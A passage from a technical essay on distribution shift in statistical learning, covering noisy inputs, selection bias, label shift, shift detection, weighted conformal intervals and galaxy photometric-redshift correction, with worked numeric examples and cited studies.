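The most direct remedy is to measure the inputs better. In *A Machine Learning Method to Infer Fundamental Stellar Parameters*, Miller, Bloom and colleagues (2014) estimated the properties of variable stars from their colours and changes in brightness. Among the stars with the most reliable labels, errors in temperature and iron content were about 15 percent lower for those with more than 40 observations than for those with fewer than 30. The typical star had 33 observations, while the Rubin survey should provide about 1,000 per star.

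If the noise is known and equal for every case, an analyst can divide the slope by its attenuation factor. This removes the compression but can double the squared error, as in the normal example. Ting warns that noise usually differs between objects, so each has its own factor and a single correction introduces new errors. Simulations could supply the factors, but astronomers often use learned estimators because they do not trust the simulations. Using full spectra instead of a few summary measurements also helps, since the noise can cancel across many correlated inputs.

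Ting also recommends errors-in-variables models, which include the size of the noise in the fit, and hierarchical Bayesian models, which can also estimate the distribution of the true inputs. These models can use unlabelled target cases in a way that weights cannot. In the normal example, the recorded inputs in the target have mean 2 and variance 2. If the noise has a known variance of 1, the true inputs must have mean 2 and variance 1, so an analyst can replace μ = 0 with μ = 2 and get the right predictions. An error in the assumed noise would carry over into these estimates.

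Another option is to reverse the regression and predict the noisy measurement from the label, as The Cannon does. The noise is then in the output, where it does not bias the slope. *Label Transfer from APOGEE to LAMOST* (Ho, Ness and colleagues, 2016) used 9,952 stars with precise APOGEE labels to learn how the much coarser spectra of another survey, LAMOST, depend on those labels. The resulting model was then used to label about 450,000 giants. This direction works best when the labels are more precise than the measurements, because the labels are now the inputs and noise in them would bias the slope.

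When the source and target have different amounts of noise, even the distribution of recorded inputs for a given label changes. If the labelled inputs are cleaner and both amounts of noise are known, an analyst can add artificial noise to the labelled inputs so that the noise levels match. This loses some information, but a line fitted to clean inputs would be too steep for noisy ones.

### Forests that average away the extremes

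A different mechanism pulls the predictions of random forests, which average many regression trees, toward the middle. In the final gravity model of Miller and colleagues, each group into which a tree sorted the data had to contain at least six training stars. The lowest surface gravity of any star was 0.705 on a logarithmic scale. When Miller and colleagues left that star out for testing, the forest could not predict a value below 1.39, the mean of the six stars with the next-lowest values.

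This would happen even with perfect measurements. In the small example without noise, suppose there are 20 labels, split 12, 6 and 2, and each piece of a tree must hold at least six. The tree cannot separate the two labels at x = 2 from the six at x = 1, so it predicts (6 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 8 = 1.75 for both values of x, although the true value at x = 2 is 4. With 60 labels in the same proportions, the six at x = 2 could have their own piece and the error would disappear. More labels at the extremes therefore remedy this problem, but they do little for attenuation. Miller and colleagues suggest a more balanced training set, but caution that it could make the predictions more variable.

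They also found that nearly all the forest's estimates of gravity and iron content lay within the central 95 percent of the training range. They attribute some of this to noise in both the inputs and the labels. The claim about label noise conflicts with Ting's derivation, at least for the fitted slope. Noisy labels can still make a plot of predictions against labels look flat. If the true labels have variance 1 and the label noise has variance 0.25, perfect predictions would have a slope of only 0.8 against the noisy labels. Steepening the predictions to correct the plot would make them less accurate.

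Miller and colleagues thought a third cause might matter most. The stars' colours mainly indicate temperature, and in the training set cool stars usually had high gravity and warm stars low gravity. As a result, the forest almost never predicted low gravity for a cool star. A forest trained only on cool stars, without colours, did about 20 percent worse, so the brightness changes alone were not enough to distinguish low-gravity cool stars from high-gravity ones.

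In such a case the estimate depends on which stars are common at each colour in the training set. The paper links the similar pattern in iron content to the survey's brightness limit, which excluded faint halo dwarfs with little iron. A deeper survey would have a different mix of stars at the same colour, and so a different relation between colour and iron content. Adapting the forest to the new survey would require either an input that separates the two kinds of star or knowledge of their proportions in that survey.

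### Labels with errors of their own

Random errors in labels average out as the sample grows, but systematic errors do not. In *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning*, Shen, Speagle and Ho (2026) trained one network on about 298,000 spectra from four surveys. The training labels came from astroNN, an earlier network trained on APOGEE results and, for ages, on measurements of stars' oscillations. Earlier work had found that astroNN overestimates the ages of young stars and underestimates those of old stars.

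The new network reproduced this error. Shen and colleagues compared its ages with published ages for 22 star clusters, each made up of stars that formed at about the same time. The network overestimated the ages of young clusters and underestimated those of old ones. A held-out test could not have revealed this, because the held-out labels also came from astroNN. Estimates for the same star from different surveys matched closely, but this agreement could not reveal the error either, because a shared error in the labels affects all the estimates equally.

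The effect varied by label. The network's estimates of iron content for 48 clusters agreed with published values about as well as those values agreed with one another. Its distance estimates were 8 to 19 percent lower than those in three outside catalogues. Shen and colleagues note that the network's distances were also about 8 percent lower than its own reference labels on held-out stars, so the network did not inherit all of that error from the labels.

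One reason for choosing astroNN's labels was that they are smoother than the survey's original measurements. Where both are available, Ting's derivation is a reason to hesitate over that choice, since random label noise reduces only precision, whereas training on compressed labels makes a model learn the wrong relation. The remedy for inherited errors is a set of independent reference labels, even a small one. Weighting more labels from the same source would leave the errors in place.

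### Selection on what the inputs leave out

The way cases get labels can also alter the relation. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) sets out the standard treatment. A typical application is wages, which researchers observe only for people who work.

Let y = βx + u be the wage a person could earn, and suppose the person works if γx + e is above zero, where u and e stand for everything unmeasured. If u and e are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the mean observed wage at x is

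βx + ρ · φ(γx) / Φ(γx)

Here Φ(γx) is the share of people at x who work, and φ is the normal density. With ρ = 0.5, the second term is 0.10 where 90 percent work, 0.40 where half do and 0.88 where only 10 percent do. The observed relation therefore has the wrong level and the wrong shape. Weighting the workers at x more heavily does not make them representative of everyone at x.

In Heckman's correction, the analyst first estimates the chance of selection from all cases, with or without labels, and then adds φ/Φ as an input to the regression. The second step works if the assumptions about u and e hold. In practice it also needs a variable that affects selection but not y, because otherwise φ/Φ can be hard to distinguish from a curve in x. In a study of wages, this variable might be the number of young children a person has, if that affects whether they work but not what they could earn. The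 analyst cannot fully confirm that assumption from the data.

Selection can also depend on the label itself. Miller and colleagues processed 9,035 spectra with software that was unreliable for stars cooler than 4,000 kelvin, and obtained labels for 5,994. Most of the other stars were too cool or their spectra were too noisy. Failed spectra of distant galaxies cause a similar problem for redshifts.

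### Correcting for a shift in the labels

If the chance of a label depends only on y, the result is label shift, also called target shift. The right weight then depends on y:

η(y) = p_target(y) / p_source(y)

This looks impossible to estimate without target labels, but the inputs contain indirect evidence. At every x,

p_target(x) / p_source(x) = Σ η(y) · p_source(y | x)

The left side can be computed from the two groups' inputs alone, and the labelled sample provides p_source(y | x). The small example with noisy inputs is a case of label shift, since recording errors depend only on the true x and each true x has a different y. At a recorded 2, the left side is 0.54/0.14 = 3.86, and three sevenths of the labelled cases have y = 1 while four sevenths have y = 4. Solving the equations for all three recorded values gives weights of 1/6, 1 and 6 for y = 0, 1 and 4. These weights recover the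 target mean of 2.70, whereas exact weights on the recorded x gave 1.91.

The equations become harder to solve accurately as the inputs get noisier. Here the analyst recovers the difference between the true shares of 2 and 1 by dividing the difference between the recorded shares by 0.6. If recording errors affected 45 percent of these cases instead of 20 percent, the divisor would be 0.1, and an error of 0.01 in the recorded difference would become an error of 0.1 in the recovered difference.

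With continuous labels, η is a whole function instead of three numbers. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, estimate it with kernels. They look for a smooth function of y that makes the weighted labelled inputs match the target inputs, and use regularisation to keep small sampling errors from causing large swings. Earlier work had shown that such estimates converge, or had assumed that η was known. Liu and Guo prove an explicit rate, with an error proportional to

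n^(−ι / (2ι + 2))

where n is the number of cases used to estimate η and ι measures how smooth η is. This is the best possible rate under their conditions. For ι = 1 it is n to the power −1/4, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many cases. If there are enough cases for this step, the weighted regression that follows learns as fast as standard kernel regression.

These guarantees are theoretical and assume that inputs and labels are bounded and that only the distribution of y has changed. If selection depends on brightness as well as on the label, the distribution of x given y may change too. Weights on y also cannot supply labels that never occur in the source, such as temperatures below 4,000 kelvin.

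### How common conditional shift is

Evidence on how often each kind of shift occurs is limited. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Jiashuo Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in the distribution of y given x were the most prevalent. This is a good reason not to assume covariate shift by default, though five datasets cannot establish how common such changes are elsewhere. Whether a shift counts as covariate shift also depends on which inputs a dataset records, as it does for galaxies with and without brightness among the covariates.

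With labels from both groups, an analyst can separate the effect of the change in mix from the effect of the change in the relation. In the small example without noise, if y at x = 2 is 5 in the target instead of 4, the original line has an average squared error of 0.16 on the labelled sample and 2.03 on the target. Weighting the source errors to match the target's mix gives 0.47. The change in mix therefore accounts for 0.31 of the increase, and the change in the relation accounts for 1.56. Improving the weights or the model using source labels alone would address only the smaller part.

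Even a few target labels can show which correction to use. In the noisy example, weighting by recorded x and weighting by y both match the target's input distribution exactly, but they imply different labels. Among 20 target cases with a recorded x of 2, about 11 should have y = 4 if the relation between recorded x and y is unchanged, and about 18 if only the distribution of y has shifted.

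## Whether a harmful shift can be detected without new labels

At first, analysts often have no target labels, only the labelled sample, a fitted estimator and a large number of target inputs. They want to know whether the inputs have changed, whether the change harms this estimator, and how large its error is now. They can detect a change by comparing the target inputs with those in the labelled sample. The harm and the size of the error also depend on the missing target labels, so analysts can't assess either without an assumption about those labels.

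### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, describes a version that uses the source-target classifier from density-ratio estimation. The analyst trains the classifier on part of a pool with equal numbers of source and target inputs, then counts how many of the remaining inputs it labels correctly as source or target. If the two distributions are identical, each guess has a 50 percent chance of being correct, so the count follows a binomial distribution. With 200 held-out inputs, 113 or more correct guesses would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so a count of 113 is evidence of a shift at the usual significance level.

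In the small example, the best classifier assigns x = 0 to the source and x = 2 to the target, and guesses at x = 1. It is right 75 percent of the time, or about 150 times in 200. With 20 held-out cases, the threshold for detecting a shift is 15 correct answers, and the same classifier reaches it about 62 percent of the time. A test may therefore fail to detect a shift simply because it used too few cases.

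Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets without a classifier. It is the distance that kernel mean matching minimises, with K again the similarity between two inputs:

MMD² = average K within the source + average K within the target − 2 × average K between the two

If the distributions are the same, the three averages cancel. In the example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives 0.43. To judge whether a value is large, the analyst shuffles the source and target marks many times and recomputes the value each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

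Both tests lose power when each input has thousands of dimensions, as images do. The analyst can instead compare the trained model's outputs. A classifier with ten classes turns each image into ten probabilities, and the analyst compares source and target on each one, usually with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the significance threshold for each is lowered from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

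Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They shifted the test sets by adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes or removing one class. They varied the strength of the shifts and affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

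| Method | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Separate tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Source-target classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The strength of the shift affected detection more than the method did. Tests on the class probabilities detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect more than half of the small ones. Rabanser and colleagues wrote that best practice for high-dimensional data had yet to emerge, and Tamang and colleagues said nearly the same in 2025.

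A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. They detected a clear shift, but the classifier was no less accurate. They also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

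Harm can also occur without any change in the inputs. If y at x = 2 changes from 4 to 5 and the distribution of x stays the same, no test on the inputs can detect the change. Tests on a model's outputs also miss any change in the inputs that leaves those outputs the same.

### Estimating the error from unlabelled cases

Weighted held-out errors, described earlier, estimate the target error if covariate shift holds and the labeled data cover the target inputs. They do not detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the earlier example with recording errors, the best-fitting model has a weighted average error of zero, even though its target predictions are 0.79 too low on average.

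The weights also have to be current. *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies target inputs that arrive one at a time while their distribution drifts. Weights based only on the latest inputs are noisy, but older inputs may be out of date. The paper's method runs several estimators, each covering a different length of time, and combines their results.

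The Pennsylvania lecture gives a bound that works even where source and target do not overlap:

target error ≤ source error + K_loss · W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the source inputs must move to turn their distribution into the target's. K_loss is the fastest rate at which the expected error can change with x. For the unweighted line in the example, W is 1 and the squared error rises by at most 0.356 between neighbouring values of x. The bound is 0.16 + 0.356 ≈ 0.52, and the true value is 0.47.

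If 20 percent of the target lies at x = 3, as in the section on extrapolation, W rises to 1.2 and the same rate gives a bound of 0.59. If y is still x squared, the true error is 3.76, because the squared error rises by more than 16 between x = 2 and x = 3. The bound is valid with the right value of K_loss, but that value cannot be determined from the labels.

Other methods rely on the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of held-out source cases. The analyst finds the confidence level below which 10 percent of those cases fall. If 25 percent of target cases fall below the same level, the estimated target error is 25 percent. For regression, the predicted standard deviation can serve as the measure of confidence. These methods assume that confidence means the same thing in both groups, which is least likely to hold far from the labeled data. For example, the Gaussian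 process fitted earlier was far too confident at x = 3 under the square law.

Disagreement between models gives firmer evidence of error, because if two predictions for the same case differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more. The unweighted line and the quadratic differ by 4.13 at x = 3, so at least one of them is off by about 2.07 or more. Agreement does not show that either model is right. A regression tree and a nearest-neighbour model both predict 4 at x = 3, which is 5 too low under the square law.

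Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, say that confidence and disagreement methods "rely on assumptions and correlations that do not hold universally". Their method trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. Since these predictions are usually poor, the method only uses them to separate large errors from small ones. It uses labelled data to choose a cutoff for the true error, above which a case counts as bad, and a cutoff for the predicted error, above which the case is flagged. It chooses these cutoffs to flag as many bad cases as possible while keeping false flags below 20 percent of all flags. In the small example, the second model would learn that the line's error is largest at x = 2, so the method would flag those cases. The flagged share would rise from 10 percent in the source to 60 percent in the target.

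The method is also sequential, so it can check for a harmful shift after every new case. Ordinary tests can't be repeated this way because false alarms accumulate. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level give at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Amoukou and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit on the share of bad cases in the target data rises above the upper limit on that share in the source data.

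Podkopaev and Ramdas built the original detection method in 2022 for streams where the true labels arrive, and it needs no assumption about the kind of shift. Without labels, the guarantee against false alarms holds only if flagged cases with small errors are no more common in the target data than in the source data.

Amoukou and colleagues tested this on thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, two of them regression problems about house prices and bicycle rentals. The second model explained less than 30 percent of the variation in the errors. Even so, the method detected 83 percent of the shifts it would have detected with true labels, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67 percent, with 41 percent false alarms.

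These shifts were favourable because, for most features, the training data kept a fifth of the cases that later became common. On US census data, where a model trained on one state was applied to other states and years, the method detected 48 percent of harmful shifts, and only 2 percent of its alarms were false. Because it missed more than half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

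### Mapping where the labels are thin

An average error over the whole target can hide regions where few labelled cases support the predictions. A map of label coverage shows these regions by comparing the number of labelled cases near each target case with the number of target cases there. The table makes this comparison for 100 labels and the target that includes x = 3, assuming that labels at the same x have a standard deviation of 1.

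| x | Labels | Share of target | Probability that an input comes from the target | Standard error of the mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10% | 14% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 30 | 30% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% | no estimate |

The fourth column shows what an ideal classifier would output if it were trained to tell source cases from target cases, with equal numbers of each. Such a classifier is useful when there are too many covariates for a simple count. Rabanser and colleagues used one to rank cases by how typical they were of the target, which is how they noticed the sixes.

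An analyst could use the map to withhold predictions at x = 3 and widen the prediction intervals at x = 2. With many covariates, though, someone has to decide which cases count as near each other, and a poor choice can make a gap look covered. Thin coverage is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, and errors can still be large in a well-covered region if the relation between the covariates and the outcome has changed there.

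### Conformal intervals under covariate shift

Conformal prediction gives each estimate an interval designed to contain the true label with a chosen probability 1 − α. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a function f on some of the labels and computes the residuals |y − f(x)| on n others. The analyst then adds one infinite residual to stand for the new case, and finds the smallest value q such that at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 residuals are no larger than q. The interval is f(x) ± q. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the n others, its residual is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the interval contains the label with probability at least 1 − α, however inaccurate f is.

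Covariate shift breaks this guarantee. Suppose the unweighted line in the example comes from earlier labels, and the analyst has 200 more, with 120 at x = 0, 60 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 2. The residuals at these points are 0.133, 0.533 and 0.8. For an 80 percent interval, q is 0.533. This interval covers 90 percent of source cases but only 40 percent of target cases, because it misses every case at x = 2.

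Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the residuals. For a new case at x, the labelled residual i and the infinite residual get the shares

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x))

p_∞ = w(x) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x))

and q is now the weighted quantile. If someone knew all n + 1 cases but not which was the new one, these shares would be the exact probabilities for each. The new residual therefore falls at or below q with probability at least 1 − α. The proof needs an unchanged relation between x and y, exact weights (up to a constant factor), and a target whose support lies inside the source's.

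With weights of 1/6, 1 and 6, q in the example becomes 0.8, and the interval at x = 2 runs from 2.4 to 4.0, which just includes the true label. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the weighted quantile grows when the shift favours difficult inputs and shrinks when it favours easy ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift.

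The interval becomes infinite when p_∞ is larger than α, because the finite residuals then have a combined share of less than 1 − α. With 20 labels, split 12, 6 and 2, the weights add up to 20, so a new case at x = 2 gives p_∞ = 6/26, or 23 percent. An 80 percent interval there is infinite until the labelled weights add up to 24. At x = 3 the true weight is infinite, so no number of source labels gives a finite interval. An infinite interval is a useful warning, but the analyst sees it only if the estimated weights are large where the true ones are.

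Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five covariates and an artificial shift in two of them. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90 percent intervals covered 82.2 percent of shifted cases. Coverage rose to 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated ones. Coverage also varied more between splits, about as much as expected given the smaller effective sample size.

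One of their classifiers, a random forest, sometimes estimated the probability that a case came from the target as exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight. They limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which was reasonable in their experiment because the shifted cases came from the same data as the rest. In an application with a real gap in coverage, the same limit could turn a justified infinite interval into a finite one.

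The guarantee is an average over possible labelled samples, so an unlucky sample can give intervals that contain the true value too rarely. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) finds that weighting generally makes this problem worse, because the weighted quantile varies more. It also shows that some safety margins are too pessimistic. In one example, the density ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest weight treats the labelled sample as 21 times smaller than it is, but those ratios imply an effective sample size of roughly 80 percent of the actual one.

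### Intervals without an estimated ratio

With images or other high-dimensional inputs, the estimated weights may be too inaccurate for any of this to work. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, propose a method, LR-QR, that never estimates the density ratio directly. It replaces the single value q with a function h(x) and minimises

E_source[pinball loss] + λ (β² E_source[h²] − 2β E_target[h])

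over h and a scaling constant β. The pinball loss charges 1 − α per unit when a residual is above h and α per unit when it is below, so on its own it would make h the 1 − α quantile of the residuals at each x. The penalty, multiplied by λ, is the squared distance between βh and the true ratio w, apart from a constant. This is the same algebra that makes least-squares ratio estimation possible, so inputs from the two groups are enough to compute it.

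With unlimited data, LR-QR covers at least 1 − α of the target if w belongs to the family of functions that h comes from. Otherwise the shortfall is at most the root-mean-square distance from w to that family. A richer family reduces this distance but needs more data.

Joshi and colleagues tried the method on microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, treating each experiment in turn as the target. The table shows the average gap between the coverage of 90 percent prediction sets and 90 percent.

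| Method | Average deviation in percentage points |
|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.56 |
| Doubly robust conformal | 2.62 |
| Weighted conformal | 4.03 |
| Method for worst-case shifts | 5.25 |
| Unweighted conformal | 5.36 |

They also ran a regression test on violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities with 127 covariates. In each of four versions, the source communities were at or below the median share of one racial group and the target communities were above it. LR-QR's coverage stayed closer to 90 percent than that of the other methods, while unweighted intervals covered too little in two versions and too much in the other two. However, the source and target communities did not overlap in the racial share, so if that share was among the inputs, no density ratio existed and none of the guarantees applied. LR-QR's good coverage in this test depended on the errors behaving similarly on both sides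 of the median.

### Two worlds with the same data

Each of these methods makes an assumption, and a short proof shows that some assumption is unavoidable. Two worlds can have the same p_source(x, y) and p_target(x) but different target labels. The labelled sample and the unlabelled target inputs then have the same distribution in both worlds. Any alarm or error estimate computed from those data therefore also has the same distribution in both, even if it uses random numbers.

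Suppose y at x = 3 is 9 in a harmless world, where the quadratic is exact, and 4 in a harmful one, where it is too high by 5. Without new labels, the available data have the same distribution in both worlds, so an alarm that goes off at most 5 percent of the time in the harmless world also goes off at most 5 percent of the time in the harmful one. The target mean is 3.70 in the harmless world and 2.70 in the harmful one, so any estimate of it has an average error of at least 0.5 in one of them. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift wherever there are labels to check it.

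The same argument works inside the labelled range if the relation between x and y can change. In one world, y at x = 2 is 4 in both groups. In the other, it is 4 in the labelled group and 5 in the target group. Assuming covariate shift rules out the second world, but neither the labelled sample nor the target inputs can confirm that assumption. Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál proved more general results of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). Rabanser and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that no one can correct a shift without assumptions.

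### What 100 random target labels add

A few labels from the target make the two worlds distinguishable. Suppose an analyst picks 100 target cases at random, obtains their labels, and averages the errors y − f(x). The result is an unbiased estimate of the model's bias on the target, whatever kind of shift there is. If s is the standard deviation of these errors, the standard error is

s / √100 = s / 10

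For the unweighted line on the original target mix, the bias is 0.33 and s is 0.6, so the standard error is 0.06 and the bias is clear. When 20 percent of the target lies at x = 3, the bias is 1.00 and the standard error is 0.17. If the labels scatter with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the original 0.33 bias rises to 0.40, and the analyst would need about 590 labels for the bias to be twice its standard error.

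The same labels can correct the estimated target mean by adding the average error to the model's average prediction. With many unlabelled inputs, the corrected mean also has a standard error of 0.06. Averaging the 100 labels without the model would give a standard error of 0.16, so even a biased model is useful here. Target labels also remove the need for weights in conformal prediction. Nine labels are enough for a finite 90 percent interval with a valid guarantee, though the interval may be wide.

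These calculations hold only if the cases are chosen at random. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the source-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and found that this could tell harmful shifts from harmless ones with few labels. This method is good for finding problems, but it can misstate the overall error. In the small example, it would select cases at x = 2, where the line's squared error is 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the target as a whole.

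Labeling 100 randomly chosen cases can also miss a rare problem. If the model fails badly in a region that contains 1 percent of the target, the sample has a 37 percent chance of including no case from that region. Some labels may also be missing. If 15 of the 100 cases yield no label and y can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the sample average could vary by up to 1.5 because of those 15 alone, unless the analyst assumes that they resemble the rest.

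## Galaxy redshifts: how far correction has worked

Galaxy surveys cannot easily measure redshifts for a random sample of their target population, because many faint galaxies yield no redshift even after long exposures. They also need unusually small average errors to study weak lensing, the slight distortion of a distant galaxy's image by matter between it and Earth. To trace how matter has clustered over time, cosmologists sort galaxies by estimated redshift into tomographic bins and compare the distortions between bins. Random errors in individual redshift estimates mostly average out within a bin, but an error in the bin's mean redshift remains. If the estimated mean is too low, the analysis infers a universe that is denser and more clustered than the real one.

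The European space telescope Euclid should measure about 1.5 billion galaxies. Its mission requires the mean redshift of each bin to be known to within 0.002(1 + z). In *Euclid*, Roster, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this requirement on simulated galaxies. A typical photo-z error for a single galaxy is about 25 times larger than this limit. If those errors were independent and averaged zero, the error in the mean for a bin of 150 million galaxies would be about 0.000004(1 + z), so nearly all of the allowed error is for bias.

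### Weighting the bright galaxies

Lima and colleagues applied importance weights to galaxy redshifts in 2008, estimating each weight by counting neighbours. The analyst draws a sphere around a labelled galaxy in colour space, just large enough to hold, for example, its 20 nearest labelled neighbours, and counts the unlabelled galaxies inside. If the two samples are the same size and the sphere holds six unlabelled galaxies, the weight is 6/20, or 0.3.

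Astronomers using this method at first fixed the number of neighbours in advance. Freeman, Izbicki and Lee (2017) chose it from the data in *A unified framework for constructing, tuning and assessing photometric redshift density estimates*, using the same squared-error formula as least-squares ratio estimation. They had data on about a million galaxies, mostly from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, of which about 466,000 had spectroscopic redshifts. From these they took 15,000 labelled and 15,000 unlabelled galaxies, with only colours as covariates. They estimated a probability distribution of redshift for each galaxy because a single number cannot represent two plausible redshifts.

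Freeman and colleagues' first labelled sample matched the unlabelled galaxies poorly. More than 90 percent of the unlabelled galaxies had weights above about 0.5, but almost none of the labelled ones did. They therefore drew a new sample of 15,000 from the full pool of labelled galaxies, keeping only those with a weight above 0.3, the highest threshold that still let them fill the sample. They then re-estimated the weights and used them to fit the redshift distributions.

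To check these distributions, they calculated the probability integral transform (PIT) of each labelled test galaxy, the probability that its predicted distribution assigns to redshifts below the true one. If the distributions are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The corrected estimates passed this check well where the weight was above about 0.5, and without the correction there were too few labels to test anything. The correction made the estimates worse where the weight was below 0.5, a region containing fewer than 8 percent of the unlabelled galaxies.

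The small example has the same trade-off, since the weighted line was better on the target as a whole but worse at x = 0. The trade-off is worthwhile for a survey of mostly faint galaxies. But much of the improvement may have come from the new selection of labels, because weights can do little where there are almost no labelled cases. Few surveys have such a large pool to choose from at the depth they need.

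The check shows whether the method works at a given weight, assuming that labelled and unlabelled galaxies with the same colours have the same redshifts. Freeman and colleagues had to use labelled galaxies for the check, so it cannot test this assumption. They considered the assumption valid up to a redshift of about 0.5, well below the range needed for Euclid and Rubin.

### Stratification by propensity score

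Another method uses the weights to sort galaxies into groups. *StratLearn-z* (Moretti, Autenrieth and colleagues, 2025) pools the labelled and target galaxies and fits a logistic regression that predicts from brightness and colours whether a galaxy is in the labelled sample. The predicted probability is the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced in 1983 for estimating causal effects. Like the output of the source-target classifier, it determines the importance weight.

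Galaxies with the same score therefore have the same weight. Among them, the covariates have the same distribution in the labelled sample as in the target, so no covariate shift remains. Few galaxies share the same score, so Moretti and colleagues rank all of them by score and divide them into five equal groups, or strata. Cochran showed in 1968 that five strata remove at least 90 percent of the bias for many distributions.

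Within each stratum, they fit two estimators to the labelled galaxies only. One smooths the redshifts of a galaxy's nearest labelled neighbours into a distribution, and the other builds the distribution from a set of smooth functions adapted to the data. The final distribution for each target galaxy is a weighted average of the two, and its mean is the photo-z. They choose the weight separately in each stratum.

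In the small example, with equal numbers of labelled and target cases, the propensity scores are 86, 50 and 14 percent at x = 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the analyst makes two strata, one for x = 0 and one for x = 1 and 2 together. A separate straight line in the second stratum passes through both labels, so the predicted target mean is 2.70, which is correct. If the analyst instead predicts a constant in each stratum, the prediction in the second is 1.75, but its true target mean is 3.00, because the labelled cases there are still mostly at x = 1. Coarse strata thus leave some of the shift uncorrected. The two lines also succeed for a simpler reason, which is that a line with a bend can follow a curve better than a straight one.

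Moretti and colleagues tested their method on 100,000 simulated galaxies with redshifts up to 2.3. They assigned galaxies to the labelled or target group by brightness in one red band, which made the labelled ones brighter. Each test used 20,000 labelled galaxies and about 63,000 targets, and they repeated the test 15 times at each of four strengths of shift. For comparison, they ran GPz, a photo-z code that uses Gaussian processes, on the same data.

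| Average over 15 repeats | StratLearn-z, no shift | GPz, no shift | StratLearn-z, strong shift | GPz, strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (true minus estimated) | 0.0012 | 0.0043 | 0.0048 | 0.0376 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.153 |
| Estimates within 0.05(1 + z) | 97.8% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| Median CRPS (lower is better) | 0.0079 | 0.0069 | 0.0112 | 0.0092 |

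The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole predicted distribution by adding up the squared gap between its cumulative distribution and a step at the true redshift. A distribution that is too wide or in the wrong place scores badly. GPz had a better median CRPS than StratLearn-z at every strength of shift. StratLearn-z did much better at high redshift, but most galaxies are at lower redshifts, where its distributions were too wide. The median over all galaxies is therefore a poor measure of performance on the minority of distant galaxies that the correction is mainly for.

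StratLearn-z had the smaller mean error even when there was no shift to correct, which Moretti and colleagues attribute to better density estimators. Its advantage then grew with the shift, from a factor of 3.6 to nearly 8. Stratification could explain this growth, but so could estimators that are less sensitive than GPz to the mix of inputs, a property nearest-neighbour methods have without any correction. Separating the two explanations would require running each estimator with and without strata. Moretti and colleagues ran GPz inside the strata but report only its PIT values, which hardly changed.

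Under the strong shift in the simulation, stratification left some difference in redshift where labels were scarcest. The last stratum held a quarter of the targets (16,087) but under 3 percent of the labelled galaxies (513). The labelled galaxies in it had a mean redshift of 1.41, compared with 1.53 for the targets. That gap was much smaller than the 0.35 between the two full samples, but in the three middle strata the means differed by less than 0.02.

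Under the strong shift, the mean error divided by 1 + z was 0.0003 for StratLearn-z and 0.0122 for GPz. Euclid requires accuracy in every redshift bin, and StratLearn-z's small mean error doesn't establish that, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in an average over all redshifts. The test was also favourable because selection depended only on brightness, which was one of the covariates. The relation between covariates and redshift was therefore the same in both groups by design.

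### Misleading measures of performance

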